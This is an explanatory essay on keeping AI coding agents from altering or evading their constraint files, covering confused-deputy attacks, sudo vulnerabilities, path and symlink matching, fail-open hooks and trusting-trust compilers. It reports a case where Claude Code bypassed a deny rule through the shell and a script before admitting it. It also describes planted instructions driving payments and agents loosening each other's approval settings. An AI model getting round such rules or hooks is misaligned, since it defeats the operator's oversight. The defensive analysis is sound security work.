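Backup tools and updaters are harder to secure because they have a good reason to write to rules.toml with their own rights. Suppose the agent may ask the backup tool to restore files, and it requests the version of rules.toml from before the administrator added a prohibition. The tool writes to the correct file, using a right it holds for this purpose, and the prohibition disappears. An updater has the same problem if the agent can choose where the new rules come from. Connecting the file's name to the right to write to it determines which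 file a trusted program changes, but not what it writes there. So the agent must also have no control over the contents, version or source of what is written.

### An approved file and a different file opened

Sudo includes a tool for almost this purpose, sudoedit, which lets users edit protected files if the sudoers file allows it. Its design keeps the user's authority separate from sudo's quite well. Sudo makes temporary copies that belong to the user, runs the editor on them with only the user's rights, and then copies the results back to the protected location.

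Even so, a flaw, CVE-2023-22809, let users edit files that the policy didn't allow. *Sudoedit can edit arbitrary files* (2023), sudo's own advisory as republished by the French academic network's security team, CERT-Renater, explains the cause. One part of sudo checked the requested files against sudoers, then produced a single list containing the user's chosen editor, a separator and the approved files. Another part used the separator to find the files to edit. But the user's choice of editor was free text that could also contain a separator, so the second part could treat some of that text as approved files.

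The flaw affected versions 1.8.0 to 1.9.12p1, and only users whom sudoers already allowed to edit something with sudoedit could exploit it. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2023-22809*, it let them write to arbitrary files with the rights of the target account, usually root. Since root can write to sudoers, a user allowed to edit one harmless file might have been able to rewrite sudoers itself.

The fix was a small check. Sudo's maintainer, Todd Miller (2023), writes in *sudo changeset 14477:2ca90805f471* that it no longer permits the separator in the editor's arguments. The sudo project released the fixed version, 1.9.12p2, on January 18, 2023, the same day as the advisory. Administrators who couldn't update immediately could set sudoedit to ignore users' choice of editor.

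The policy check received the right list of files and applied sudoers correctly, but sudo then mixed the approved names with text from the user and misread the result. The working test for constraint files would miss this kind of failure because it covers only the policy check's decision. It must also require that *the system carries out exactly the action it approved*.

This repair is a text check, the kind of repair that failed at Tymshare, but it works here because there is only one separator to look for. In a more thorough design, the checking part would open the approved files and pass them on already open, leaving the other part no file names to misread. Sudoedit had failed as a deputy before. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, described a flaw in version 1.6.8 that could expose a protected file if someone replaced a temporary copy with a link to it.

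### When the deputy is an agent

So far, the agent has been the caller and an ordinary program has been the deputy. An agent can also be the deputy, because it often has rights that the people who deal with it or write the documents it reads don't have.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal definition of this case. They describe permissions as a set *R* of pairs, where (*a*, *b*) ∈ *R* means that *a* may access or influence *b*. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target on a user's request and

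(*user*, *target*) ∉ *R* but (*agent*, *target*) ∈ *R*.

In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to access the personnel database, but the agent is, because it needs the database for administrative tasks. If the agent answers, it has used its own rights when it should have used the employee's. The definition also fits the formatter, with the barred agent as the user and the formatter as the agent.

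Taken literally, the formula covers too much. An assistant that tells employees how many vacation days they have left also reads a database that they can't open, and the company installed it to do so. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) has a similar definition with four conditions:

1. The user lacks a privilege.
2. The deputy has it.
3. The user sends the deputy a request.
4. As a consequence, the deputy exercises the privilege.

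The paper applies this definition to the overwritten billing file. But if users have no right to write to STAT, the compiler's ordinary statistics also meet the four conditions, since each user's request causes a write to that file. The difference is that a user chose BILL, whereas the compiler's programmers chose STAT. Siu and colleagues add, in words, that the agent should have acted with the user's permissions. Telling the two cases apart depends mostly on this addition, but a program can't determine from the permission graph whose permissions should apply, so someone has to decide that for each task.

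*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways in which agents differ from the deputies of operating systems. An agent's decision depends on a prompt and is probabilistic. Its chain of authority runs through people, operators, harnesses, sub-agents and outside services. A hostile request reaches it as content in an email or document instead of as an explicit call to a program.

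The paper gives an example of such a chain. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The sub-agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the tool carries out the request. The payment service can verify the caller's identity, but it can't detect that an email caused the call.

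A language model may also be a more compliant deputy than a compiler. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that models are generally not trained to question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it. The paper also describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission sets up and launches another agent that has it. A ban on editing rules.toml must therefore apply to every agent the barred agent can start.

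### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers often build agents with frameworks, which are libraries that connect a model to its tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) audited LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. It examined whether these frameworks check the actual values in a tool call before running the tool, using fixed code that refuses the call if anything goes wrong.

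The audit covered fixed versions of the public source code for LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent can call. This is the sense of "capability" in the paper's title, which differs from Hardy's. By default, none of them checks whether a call is allowed with the specific values it contains. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the model's values. They can check that an account number has the right format, but not whether the agent may pay that account. Stripe's toolkit restricts the kinds of action and the scope of the access key, then forwards the amounts and customers that the model supplies.

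Mellafe Zuvic presents these findings as documented design choices, not as vulnerabilities. The frameworks leave this check to the developer, who can add it by, for example, requiring a person to approve calls. The problem arises when a developer gives the agent tools that can do damage and relies on the defaults. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote servers, which may have their own checks.

A demonstration used real LangChain tools with a simulated merchant account. A fixed output took the place of a model that had followed a planted instruction. It contained a request to change the account that receives the merchant's money. LangChain's default code made the change. The same request failed when it had to pass through ScopeGate, a gate that Mellafe Zuvic wrote for the purpose.

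ScopeGate applies a policy that the operator writes, and no part of the policy may come from a model's output. Let *T* be the set of permitted tools, *A*ₖ the permitted values for a restricted argument *k*, and *c* the highest permitted payment. The gate allows a call to tool *t* with argument values *a*ₖ and payment *m* only if

*t* ∈ *T*, *a*ₖ ∈ *A*ₖ for every restricted argument *k*, and 0 ≤ *m* ≤ *c*.

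If the policy requires it, the call must also include a trusted key that guards against repeating an operation. The payment conditions apply only to tools that move money. The gate rejects all other calls, including any that cause an error in the gate.

Mellafe Zuvic tested the gate in three ways:

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 48 prepared attacks, such as altered spellings, wrong data types and odd amounts | 0 allowed |
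| 40 rounds against a model that saw the reason for each refusal | 0 of 29 unauthorized attempts allowed |
| 10 legitimate requests | 0 refused |

In the second test, nine of the remaining rounds produced malformed calls and two produced harmless ones, which the gate allowed. The attacking model was GLM-5.2.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The gate's author also wrote the 48 attacks, which exposed a bug in an earlier prototype that let through an amount that wasn't a number, so the zero comes from a version fixed with the help of the same tests. Even if the 29 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. Mellafe Zuvic says the results apply only to these attacks and this attacker, and leaves longer attacks, timing attacks and policy poisoning through other agents to future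 work.

As with Anderson's tiger teams, failed attacks prove little. A better reason for confidence is that the core of the gate is about twenty lines of pseudocode, which a person can read in full. But that code only compares the call with the operator's lists and does not check on whose behalf the agent is acting. If an agent serves two merchants whose accounts are both on the list, a planted instruction could make it send one merchant's money to the other, and the gate would allow it.

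That gap is Hardy's problem again, because the right to pay an account isn't connected to the person whose request it serves. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design from October, tries to connect them. It ties each right to a purpose, and a reference monitor outside the model tracks who holds the right and how it was passed on. The monitor checks every operation that moves data, including emails, writes to memory and the creation of new sub-agents.

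A gate like ScopeGate is useful for a rules file even without this refinement. None of the agent's tasks require changing rules.toml, so the operator can leave the file off every list of permitted outputs, whoever makes the request. This works only if every call must go through the gate and the formatter opens the same file that the gate approved.

### Agents that can write each other's settings

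In September 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a case in which the trusted program was a second coding agent on the same machine (summarized in Willison, 2025, *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*). He had earlier shown that a planted instruction could lead the coding agent GitHub Copilot to change its own settings so that it no longer asked the user for approval. Agents had since begun to restrict changes to their own settings, but two agents on one machine, such as Copilot and Claude Code, could still write to each other's. One agent could therefore loosen the other's restrictions, and the second could then loosen the first's. According to Rehberger, this was possible with the tools and default settings of the time.

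If *n* agents share a machine and each has its own settings file, there are *n*² agent-file pairs. Locking each agent out of its own file still leaves *n*(*n* − 1) pairs open, which is six for three agents. Each vendor can truthfully say that its agent can't edit its own rules, even though the other agents can still edit them.

Vendors have since blocked some of these pairs. The protected folders in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* include Claude Code's own and those of some other development tools, such as VS Code, but not the .codex folder used by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In OpenAI's *Permissions*, the standard profile for working in a project keeps .codex read-only unless the user overrides this, and lets the agent write elsewhere in the project. OpenAI's documentation lists other protected folders, but not Claude Code's. An administrator who runs both agents should therefore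 add the missing folders by hand, which Codex supports by letting a profile make any folder in the project read-only.

VS Code can run Copilot, Claude and Codex, but Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises, "Don't assume that a setting for one harness protects another." The editor can ask for approval before an agent edits a sensitive file, but the guide warns that this doesn't guarantee protection against changes made by commands and other tools.

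Microsoft's strictest response is for organizations that manage Copilot's restrictions centrally. Claude and Codex can't enforce those restrictions, so VS Code disables both agents wherever the restrictions apply, unless an administrator makes an exception. This removes the second deputy, but the organization has to do without both agents. An exception brings the problem back because, as Microsoft notes, it doesn't make Claude or Codex enforce the restrictions.

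Willison took the report as a reason to run coding agents in a locked-down container, an environment with its own files. If two agents run in separate containers, neither can reach settings in the other's home folder, and nobody has to maintain a list of every vendor's folders. But two agents working on the same project usually need to share the project folder, which holds some of their settings. Those files have to be made read-only for both agents from outside the containers.

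## Does a rule still mean what its author wrote when it is read?

A rule's effect can change without anyone editing the rule. Rules usually refer to things such as folders, users, machines or commands by name, and what a name refers to when the harness applies the rule depends on something outside the rule.

*Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) describes a case from November 2026, when Laura Bell Main was using Claude Code to build a training course in secure software development. The code was in one repository and the teaching material in another, and each had a folder called "content". The teaching material deliberately included fake passwords and insecure code for learners to find. A deny rule in the code repository's settings file was meant to stop the agent from editing that repository's own content folder.

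The rule gave the folder's location relative to the current directory, the folder where the session is working at the moment. Bell Main thought it was relative to the repository that held the settings file. The session started in the code repository and then moved to the teaching repository, where the real work was. From then on, the rule blocked the teaching repository's content folder, which the agent was supposed to edit, and did not protect the folder it was written for.

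After the refusal, the agent said it would make the same change through the shell, the program that runs typed commands. Bell Main replied that the permissions were now fixed and told it to carry on. When the rule blocked the agent again later, it stopped, admitted it had worked around the rule more than once, and said it should have asked first.

Bell Main had also misread the refusals at first, taking them for an overcautious filter for dangerous content, and told the agent to loosen the rule for that folder. The agent then traced the refusals to the settings file in the other repository. A mistaken refusal can therefore do harm too, because it gives the person in charge a reason to weaken the rules.

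The case fails the working test for constraint files. The harness's verdict on the same edit to the same file could change with the agent's current directory. That directory is part of *x*, everything else that the agent can affect, because an agent can change it with an ordinary command. A second rule had the same fault. It was meant to keep the agent from reading a repository file of a kind that often holds passwords, but it no longer protected the file when the session moved to another directory.

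### Where a path starts

Anthropic documents four places where a path pattern in Claude Code can start:

| The pattern starts from | What determines that place |
| --- | --- |
| the current directory | where the session is working, which the agent can change |
| a folder tied to the settings file | for project settings, the session's primary working directory |
| the home folder | the user's account |
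| the root of the file system | nothing in the session |

The obvious fix for Bell Main was to change one character so that the pattern would start from the primary working directory. Bell Main didn't apply it right away because that directory depends on where a session starts, and the problem had come from a session that started in one place and worked in another.

Going by Anthropic's documentation, the fix would probably have worked in this session. The primary working directory stays the same until the user moves the session with a command that the model can't call. With the fix, the user could still choose the folder, but the agent couldn't. If the user started a session in the teaching repository, Claude Code wouldn't load the code repository's project settings, so the rule would be absent.

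A path from the root of the file system doesn't have this problem, but people who share a settings file often keep the project in different places, so a path that is right on one machine may not exist on another. A rule that uses such a path fits better in each developer's own settings, which apply to every project on that machine.

Moving a rule to another file can also change what it covers. Anthropic gives the example of a deny rule for a folder called "secrets". In a project's settings, the rule covers the project's "secrets" folder. If it is moved unchanged to the user's settings, it instead covers a folder of that name inside Claude Code's own configuration folder, leaving the project's folder unprotected.

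A relative pattern that is just a folder name matches differently in allow and deny rules. An allow rule matches only a folder of that name directly inside the current directory, while a deny rule matches folders of that name at any depth below it. This seems sensible for an ambiguous pattern, since a mistake leads to an unnecessary question or refusal rather than an unwanted edit.

### When a check can't do its work

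Before changing anything, Bell Main had another AI agent review the proposed fix. The reviewing agent found that the deny rule covered only the built-in editing tools and the file commands that the harness recognizes in the shell. The working agent had used a script that opened the files itself, which such rules don't cover. The reviewing agent also found that nothing protected the settings file and the guard scripts from edits.

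The guard scripts were hooks meant to catch what the rule missed. They didn't handle some ways of writing a path, and they let the action through if a helper tool wasn't installed. A check *fails open* if the action goes ahead when the check can't work, and *fails closed* if the action stops.

Hooks in Claude Code fail open by default, which means that when a hook fails, the request continues to the ordinary permission rules. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook blocks an action by returning 2 as its exit code, the number every program returns when it ends. Returning 1 normally doesn't block the action, though a programmer might expect it to, since 1 means failure by Unix convention. A hook also doesn't block if it prints invalid output, if someone mistyped its location in the settings so that it never runs, or if it exceeds its time limit and the harness cancels it. The default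 limit is ten minutes for a hook that checks a tool call.

Since version 2.1.295, users can set a hook so that its failure blocks the action. This setting wouldn't have blocked anything when Bell Main's helper was missing, because the scripts returned 0, which the harness treated as success. Only such a script's author can make it fail closed, by having it return 2 whenever it can't complete the check.

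The difference matters most if the agent can affect whether a check fails. When the check fails open, the agent can turn a refusal into a permission. When it fails closed, the agent can at most cause extra refusals. This suggests a weaker, one-sided version of the working test. Let *D*₀(*q*, *R*) be the verdict that the rules' author intended for request *q* under rules *R*. Then the system passes if

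*D*₀(*q*, *R*) = refuse implies *D*(*q*, *R*, *x*) = refuse

for every *x* that the agent can bring about. A system that passes may still refuse too much. Bell Main's rule refused too much in one repository and too little in the other, so it failed this version as well.

Bell Main put off the fix until it could pass three tests:

- In a fresh session, the harness must deny both an edit and a shell write to the protected folder. This must hold when the session is working in the top folder, in a subfolder and in the other repository.
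- Each hook must block relative paths, paths through links and paths that go up to a parent folder, and it must fail closed if its helper tool is missing.
- The harness must deny edits to the agent's own settings and hooks.

The first test has six cases, and its result depends on which shell command the tester picks. Anthropic says the deny rule also covers file commands that the harness recognizes, so a test with one of those could succeed while scripts like the agent's still got through. It would be better to test the route the agent took. Until the tests were done, Bell Main kept the session in the code repository and had the agent reach the other repository by its full path. This failed once, when the agent changed folders during a task.

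### Several names for one file

A full path can also be misleading if it contains a symbolic link, a small file that points to another location. Programs that open the link normally get the file it points to. UT Austin's course slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, give the example of an agent confined to a folder called "repo". The agent requests a path inside that folder that links to a payroll file elsewhere on the machine. A check that only compares the text of the path would allow the request. The slides therefore recommend first resolving the path, which means following all links and references to parent folders to find the true location, and then checking whether that location is inside the permitted folder.

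Anthropic goes a step further, and Claude Code checks the requested path *p* as well as the location *t*(*p*) that it leads to. Its two kinds of rule combine the results in opposite ways:

- An allow rule applies only if it matches *p* **and** *t*(*p*).
- A deny rule applies if it matches *p* **or** *t*(*p*).

If either name is suspicious, that counts against the request. Claude Code's editing tools also refuse to write when the requested path is itself a link, and direct the model to the target instead. They also refuse if the harness can't work out where a path leads, for example because several links form a loop.

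A rule may also contain a path that goes through a link. On a Mac, the system folder /etc is a link to /private/etc. Before version 2.1.268 of Claude Code, a deny rule for /etc didn't cover a request for /private/etc. The update improved protection by extending such rules to both paths, but it also changed the effect of rules that nobody had edited.

Letter case can also affect what a rule matches. Windows and Mac disks usually treat "Rules.toml" and "rules.toml" as one file, while Linux normally treats them as two. A matcher should follow the conventions of the system that will carry out the request. Claude Code ignores case when matching web domains and commands for PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, because case makes no difference in either.

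Many programs handle variant spellings by converting each name to a canonical form, a single standard spelling, before comparing it. This works only if every program involved uses the same canonical form. *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, describes a 2020 flaw in F5 network equipment. A front-end server decided which web requests to pass to a second server, but the two simplified web addresses differently, so the second could act on a different address from the one the first had approved.

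### The gap between check and use

The harness resolves a path to find where it leads, but the tool opens the file slightly later. If the path goes through a folder that the agent can write to, a process the agent started earlier could redirect a link in between, and the harness would approve one file but open another. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The old sudoedit flaw, in which someone could replace a temporary copy with a link, had a similar cause.

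Claude Code partly addresses this. Anthropic says that when a tool opens a file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location the permission check approved. If the tool confirms this before opening the file, the path could still change between the two steps, but the gap is much shorter.

A program can close the gap completely by first opening the file in a way that doesn't change it, then querying the operating system to find out which file it has open. It checks that file against the rules and does its work on the same open file. Redirecting the link once the file is open has no effect, because the program no longer uses the name.

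Some gaps between writing a rule and reading it last much longer. Suppose a user permanently approves the command that runs a project's tests. The agent can edit the tests, so the same command may do something quite different a month later. The user approved only the command's name, and checking where a path leads would not reveal the change.

### Rules that depend on other rules

The effect of a rule can also depend on the other rules in the file. Because sudo applies the last entry that matches, an administrator can't tell what a line does without reading every line after it. Someone who adds an entry at the end of the file may undo a restriction at the top without knowing it exists.

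Claude Code avoids most of this problem by checking deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. A deny rule in any settings file overrides an allow rule in any other, so a colleague's new allow rule can't weaken it.

The order of the lines still matters for file patterns, because a pattern that begins with an exclamation mark removes paths from the deny rules listed before it. Anthropic lets these patterns affect only rules from the same source, so one in a project's file can't cancel a deny rule from an organization's managed settings.

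### Two rules that sudo misapplied

In some past sudo flaws, a value supplied by the user altered what a sudoers entry did, even though the file was correct and unchanged.

A sudoers entry can let someone run a command as any user except root. In *Sudo*, Miller (2019), sudo's maintainer, explains how the flaw CVE-2019-14287 defeated such entries. Unix identifies users by number, and root's number is 0. Sudo accepts a number in place of a user name, even if no user has that number. It checked that the requested number wasn't root's, then asked the operating system to switch to that user. But the system calls for switching users treat one number as an instruction to change nothing. Sudo was already running as root, so when someone requested that number, the command ran as root too.

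The log also recorded the special number, rather than root, as the target user, so an administrator looking for commands run as root would have missed these. Sudo 1.8.28, released on October 14, 2019, fixed the flaw.

Only entries that allowed *any* user were affected. If an entry lists the permitted users instead, sudo refuses an unexpected number because it matches none of them. An exclusion has to cover every value that leads to root, because any value it misses gets through. Likewise, in a constraint file, an allow rule that fails to match may block the agent unnecessarily, while a deny rule that fails to match may leave nothing to stop it.

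The other flaw, CVE-2025-32462, let users choose which machine's rules sudo applied. Organizations often copy one sudoers file to all their computers, with entries that name the machine they are for. Sudo has an option that lets users list their rights on another machine, and *CVE-2025-32462* (Miller, 2025) reports that sudo also accepted this option when users ran commands or edited files. Someone with full rights on a test machine and none on the payroll server could therefore have had full rights on both.

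The flaw affected versions 1.8.8 to 1.9.17 and was fixed in version 1.9.17p1. To exploit it, users needed an entry in the sudoers file, but the entry didn't have to be for the machine they were using. Entries that applied to all machines were unaffected because they didn't name a specific machine.

This is close to what happened to Bell Main. In both cases, the rule named a place, and whoever was subject to the rule could affect which place the name referred to. However, Claude Code worked as documented, while sudo had a bug.

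### Why parsers disagree

In the 2019 flaw, sudo and the operating system interpreted the same number differently. Research in language-theoretic security (LangSec) treats such disagreements as a basic cause of insecurity. Momot, Bratus and colleagues name two patterns behind input-handling bugs in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*. In one, the check isn't suited to the input, as with Bell Main's hooks and unfamiliar paths. In the other, which they call a parser differential, two components interpret the same input differently.

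The theory comes from *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, a 2011 article by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, which treats a program's valid inputs as a language with a grammar. Checking an input then means deciding whether it belongs to the language, which gets harder as the grammar gets more complex. Regular languages are the simplest, and a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize them. Deterministic context-free languages also allow nesting, such as brackets within brackets, and recognizing them requires a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. For the most complex languages, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an input is valid.

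When one component checks a text and another acts on it, security depends on both reading it the same way. An algorithm can determine whether two grammars describe the same language if the languages are regular or deterministic context-free, but Sassaman and colleagues point out that no general algorithm can do this for more powerful classes. They conclude that designers should make input languages as simple as the task allows, and that a system whose inputs are hard to parse can't be made secure in practice.

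This led Sassaman and colleagues to criticize well-known advice from the early internet, that programs should be strict in what they send and tolerant in what they accept. Tolerant parsers keep systems working together, but each one interprets faulty or unusual input in its own way. In one of their examples, a certificate meant to prove a website's identity contained several names. The OpenSSL library reported only the first name, Internet Explorer also accepted the certificate for two banks' websites, and Firefox accepted it for any site.

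A similar problem affected real permissions files in Apple's iOS, which stores apps' permissions in XML, a text format. Ali and Smith recount that in 2020 a researcher known as Siguza found a malformed comment that several parsers in iOS accepted but read differently. A strict parser would have rejected the file. After the comment's opening characters, one parser moved ahead by three places and another by two, so one ignored a stretch of text as part of a comment while the other read it as content. An app's permissions could therefore depend on which parser read them.

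But a simple grammar doesn't ensure that two programs interpret a file the same way. Sassaman and colleagues praise JSON, the format of Claude Code's settings, as close to what they recommend for exchanging nested data. Ali and Smith point out that JSON's specification advises against using the same name twice in one object but doesn't forbid it or determine which value counts. Some parsers keep one value and some keep the other. If a settings file contained two deny lists under the same name, a tool that audits settings could read one list while the harness applied the other, even though both programs used the same grammar.

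Two programs may build the same structure from a text and still interpret it differently. GitLab, a code-hosting service, had a front server that rewrote certain upload requests before passing them on. It recognized them by the method named at the start of the request. The server behind it also accepted an extra line that could override that method, but the front server ignored this line.

Ali and Smith are more optimistic than Sassaman and colleagues about verifying that two parsers agree, which means that they accept the same texts *and* break them down in the same way. An older result shows that an algorithm can check this stricter condition for any two context-free grammars, even though no algorithm can decide in general whether two such grammars accept the same texts. The method adds brackets around everything that a grammar rule produces, which makes the structure visible in the text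 and the grammar deterministic. The result doesn't help much with existing software, because few real parsers follow an explicit grammar and their checks are usually scattered throughout the program. It could help someone designing a new format for constraint files.

Shell commands are at the other extreme. The shell is a full programming language, and what a command does can depend on variables and files that change while it runs. No matcher that reads the text beforehand can always tell which programs will start. This is the underlying reason Anthropic warns against treating rules about command text as a security boundary. UT Austin calls such rules guardrails against accidents, which seems fair.

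### Which repairs remove the dependence?

Each of the repairs in use deals with a different part of the problem:

| Repair | What it removes | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start the path at the root | dependence on the current directory | links along the path |
| Check a link and its target | confusion between the two names | a change after the check |
| Confirm the location again before opening | most of the gap between check and use | a change in the time that remains |
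| Open the file, check it, then use it | dependence on the name after opening | files that the tool opens later |
| Refuse what the parser can't read | input that the check doesn't understand | input that two parsers read differently |
| Parse once and pass on the result | disagreement between two parsers | a misreading by the single parser |

In repairs that only narrow the problem, a later component interprets the name again. A second check makes the two interpretations more likely to agree but can't guarantee it. The system no longer depends on that agreement when the later component receives the result of the first interpretation, such as an open file or a parsed list, and has nothing left to interpret.

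The fix for sudo's machine names is of this stronger kind. Once sudo stops accepting a machine name from users who run commands, they can't use one to affect whether a command is allowed. For the special user number, rejecting that one value was enough, but only because the system calls have no other values with a hidden meaning. A more general safeguard would be for sudo to check with the operating system which user it is running as after the switch, and stop if that user is root. This would check the actual user rather than the name, just as a well-written program checks the file it has opened.

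Refusing input the parser can't read is useful because it makes the check fail closed, but it wouldn't have caught the F5 or GitLab flaws, where the servers parsed the same request successfully but interpreted it differently. Claude Code is less strict with shell commands. If it can't fully parse a command, it asks the user for approval instead of treating the command as harmless, and it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. The protection therefore depends on the user's decision.

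Checking the object doesn't fully protect the constraint file, because the harness finds that file by name. The operating system attaches access settings to the file itself, so a ban on writing to rules.toml holds under any name the agent uses to reach it. But on Unix, replacing the file under a given name requires permission to write to the folder, not to the old file. The administrator therefore has to protect the folder and every folder above it, or the harness may read a different file from the one the ban protects.

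A harness can also run a command without having a shell interpret it. Anthropic lets users define a hook as a program and a list of arguments, which the harness passes on exactly as written, without a shell. A tool for agents could work the same way, with one field for the program and one for each argument. The operating system would then start the same program that the matcher checked. The matcher could still be wrong about what that program does, because the program interprets its own arguments and may start other programs, which a sandbox would need to limit.

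## What if the agent can change the software that enforces the rules?

The rules may then stop limiting the agent, even if their text and everything they refer to stay the same. The working test for constraint files treats the verdict as a function *D* of the request, the rules and whatever else the agent can affect. In practice, *D* is a program stored on disk. If the agent can rewrite the matcher so that it allows every request, the harness computes a different function, and rules.toml no longer affects the verdict.

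Anderson's tamperproof requirement therefore applies to everything that helps produce a verdict, including the matcher's code, the libraries it loads, the settings it reads at startup, and the tools that build and update it. An agent that can't change the current matcher gains just as much by influencing the version that an updater installs next week.

### An inventory for the example installation

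Assume that the administrator put the harness in a system folder, and that the agent can write only to the workspace and its own summary. The enforcement software then consists of these parts:

| Component | What it does for the verdict | Can the agent write it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| matcher | compares the tool call with rules.toml | no |
| hook | runs the helper and blocks the call if there is a problem | no |
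| helper program | looks for the problem | yes, it is one of the project's scripts |
| the harness's libraries | do part of its work, such as parsing rules.toml | no |
| the helper's libraries | do part of the helper's work | yes, if they are in the project |
| start-up settings | determine where rules.toml is and which hooks run | yes, if the harness reads any from the workspace |
| build tools | turn source code into the harness | no, but it may be able to edit the build instructions |
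| updater | replaces the harness with a newer version | no, but it may be able to affect the source of the update |
| operating system | runs all of this and enforces file permissions | no |

Preventing the agent from editing the hook does little if the agent can edit the helper, because the hook only acts on the helper's result. Deleting the helper could work as well as rewriting it, because many hooks fail open, meaning they allow an action when the check can't run. The build tools and the updater are easy to overlook because they don't run while the agent is working.

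The influence graph can include them if we also draw an arrow from one thing to another whenever the first configures, builds or updates the second, or supplies code to it. Let *L* be the set of all code and settings files from which a chain of arrows leads to the verdict, and let *W* be the set of files that the agent can write, directly or through a confused deputy. The agent can't tamper with enforcement through files if

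*W* ∩ *L* = ∅,

which means that no file is in both sets. An administrator can usually keep *W* small. Finding all of *L* is harder, because programs load many files that nobody thinks of as part of them.

### A library from the caller's folder

Sudo had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-32463. One sudo option lets a user run a command with a folder of their choice as its root directory (the top of the file system). The option is supposed to work only if the sudoers file allows it.

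According to *CVE-2025-32463* (Miller, 2025), a change in version 1.9.14 made sudo look up paths inside the chosen folder while it was still evaluating sudoers. The files it could find there included a system configuration file that affects which libraries a program loads. A user could therefore supply their own configuration file and use it to make sudo load a library they had also supplied.

Sudo runs as root, so the library's code did too. It ran before sudo had finished checking the user's permissions, so a refusal would have come too late to stop it. Users could run any command as root even if sudoers had no entry for them. The flaw with machine names in the previous section was less serious in this respect, because it helped only people who already had an entry in the file.

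This didn't require changing sudoers, so sudo's checks on the file's owner and access mode would have found nothing wrong. The chosen folder had become part of *L*, and the user could write to it.

The flaw affected versions 1.9.14 to 1.9.17 on systems that support the configuration file. Attackers were reportedly exploiting it, according to an alert from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *Active Exploitation of CVE-2025-32463 in the Sudo Command-line Utility*. Version 1.9.17p1 reverted the change. Miller also marked the option as deprecated and announced that a later release would remove it, because supporting a user-chosen root directory is error-prone and few people seem to need it. Removing the option permanently takes the user's folder out of *L*, whereas a check on the folder's contents would have had to anticipate every file that sudo might load from it.

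A harness can easily have the same problem. Coding agents normally start inside the project folder, and many programs look for settings or libraries in the folder where they start. The harness should therefore load its own code and the administrator's rules before it reads anything from the workspace, and never load workspace code into its own process.

### Thompson's compiler

An administrator can't settle the matter just by reading the matcher's source code, as Thompson (1984) explained in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

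People read source code, but a computer runs the executable that a compiler produces from it. The C compiler was itself written in C, so its programmers used each version to compile the next. Thompson's argument builds on this in four steps:

1. A program can print a complete copy of its own source code, and the copy can include any amount of additional material.
2. A compiler can retain knowledge that is no longer in its source. To add a symbol for the vertical tab character, programmers have to write the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source once. After they have compiled and installed that version, the source can use the new symbol in place of the number, because the installed compiler already translates it. The number is passed on from one executable to the next.
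3. Someone could change the compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this.
4. A further change could detect when the compiler is compiling itself, and add both changes to the result. Once the altered compiler is installed, its author can restore the original source.

From then on, the source code of both the login program and the compiler is clean. But anyone who compiles the compiler's clean source with the installed compiler gets another altered compiler, which adds the secret password to the login program. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

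The argument about the login program also applies to the matcher. Even if rules.toml and the source code for the matcher and compiler were all correct, the installed matcher could still allow a request that the rules forbid.

Thompson chose a compiler only as an example, and said that any program that handles other programs would do, down to the microcode inside a processor. The lower the level, the harder such a change is to find. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) confirms Thompson's point for a small utility that build systems run after the compiler to remove unneeded information from finished programs. The paper shows that this utility alone can carry a hidden change through the construction of a complete Linux distribution. It can also affect programs in several languages, while a compiler affects only programs in the language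 it compiles. An inventory that lists only the compiler is therefore incomplete.

### Checking a compiler with another compiler

The first practical answer with a proof came 25 years after the lecture, in Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). Wheeler's method develops an idea that Henry Spencer posted briefly in 1998, and uses a second compiler to check whether a suspect compiler's executable matches its published source.

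Write *compile*(*s*, *k*) for the executable that compiler *k* produces from source *s*. Let *C* be the suspect compiler's executable and *s* its published source. Let *p* be the source of its parent, the compiler that supposedly produced *C*. Finally, let *T* be a trusted compiler from somewhere else. The tester compiles twice:

*stage1* = *compile*(*p*, *T*)

*stage2* = *compile*(*s*, *stage1*)

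If *stage2* is identical to *C*, bit for bit, then *C* corresponds to its source.

The method works even though two different compilers almost never produce the same executable from the same source. The executable *stage1* will differ from the original parent compiler, but both are translations of *p*, so they should behave the same way and therefore produce the same output when they compile *s*. If *C* contains a hidden change that isn't in the source, *stage2* won't contain it and the comparison will fail, unless *T* happens to introduce exactly the same change.

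Wheeler proves this formally under several assumptions. *T* must handle the programming language as *p* requires, and the compiler that *p* describes must always produce the same output from the same input. The tester also needs good reason to believe that *T*, the machines and the comparison program contain nothing that would affect the result. *T* can be slow and limited, and it could even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect the test. If its owner never releases it, attackers would find it very hard to prepare for. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry.

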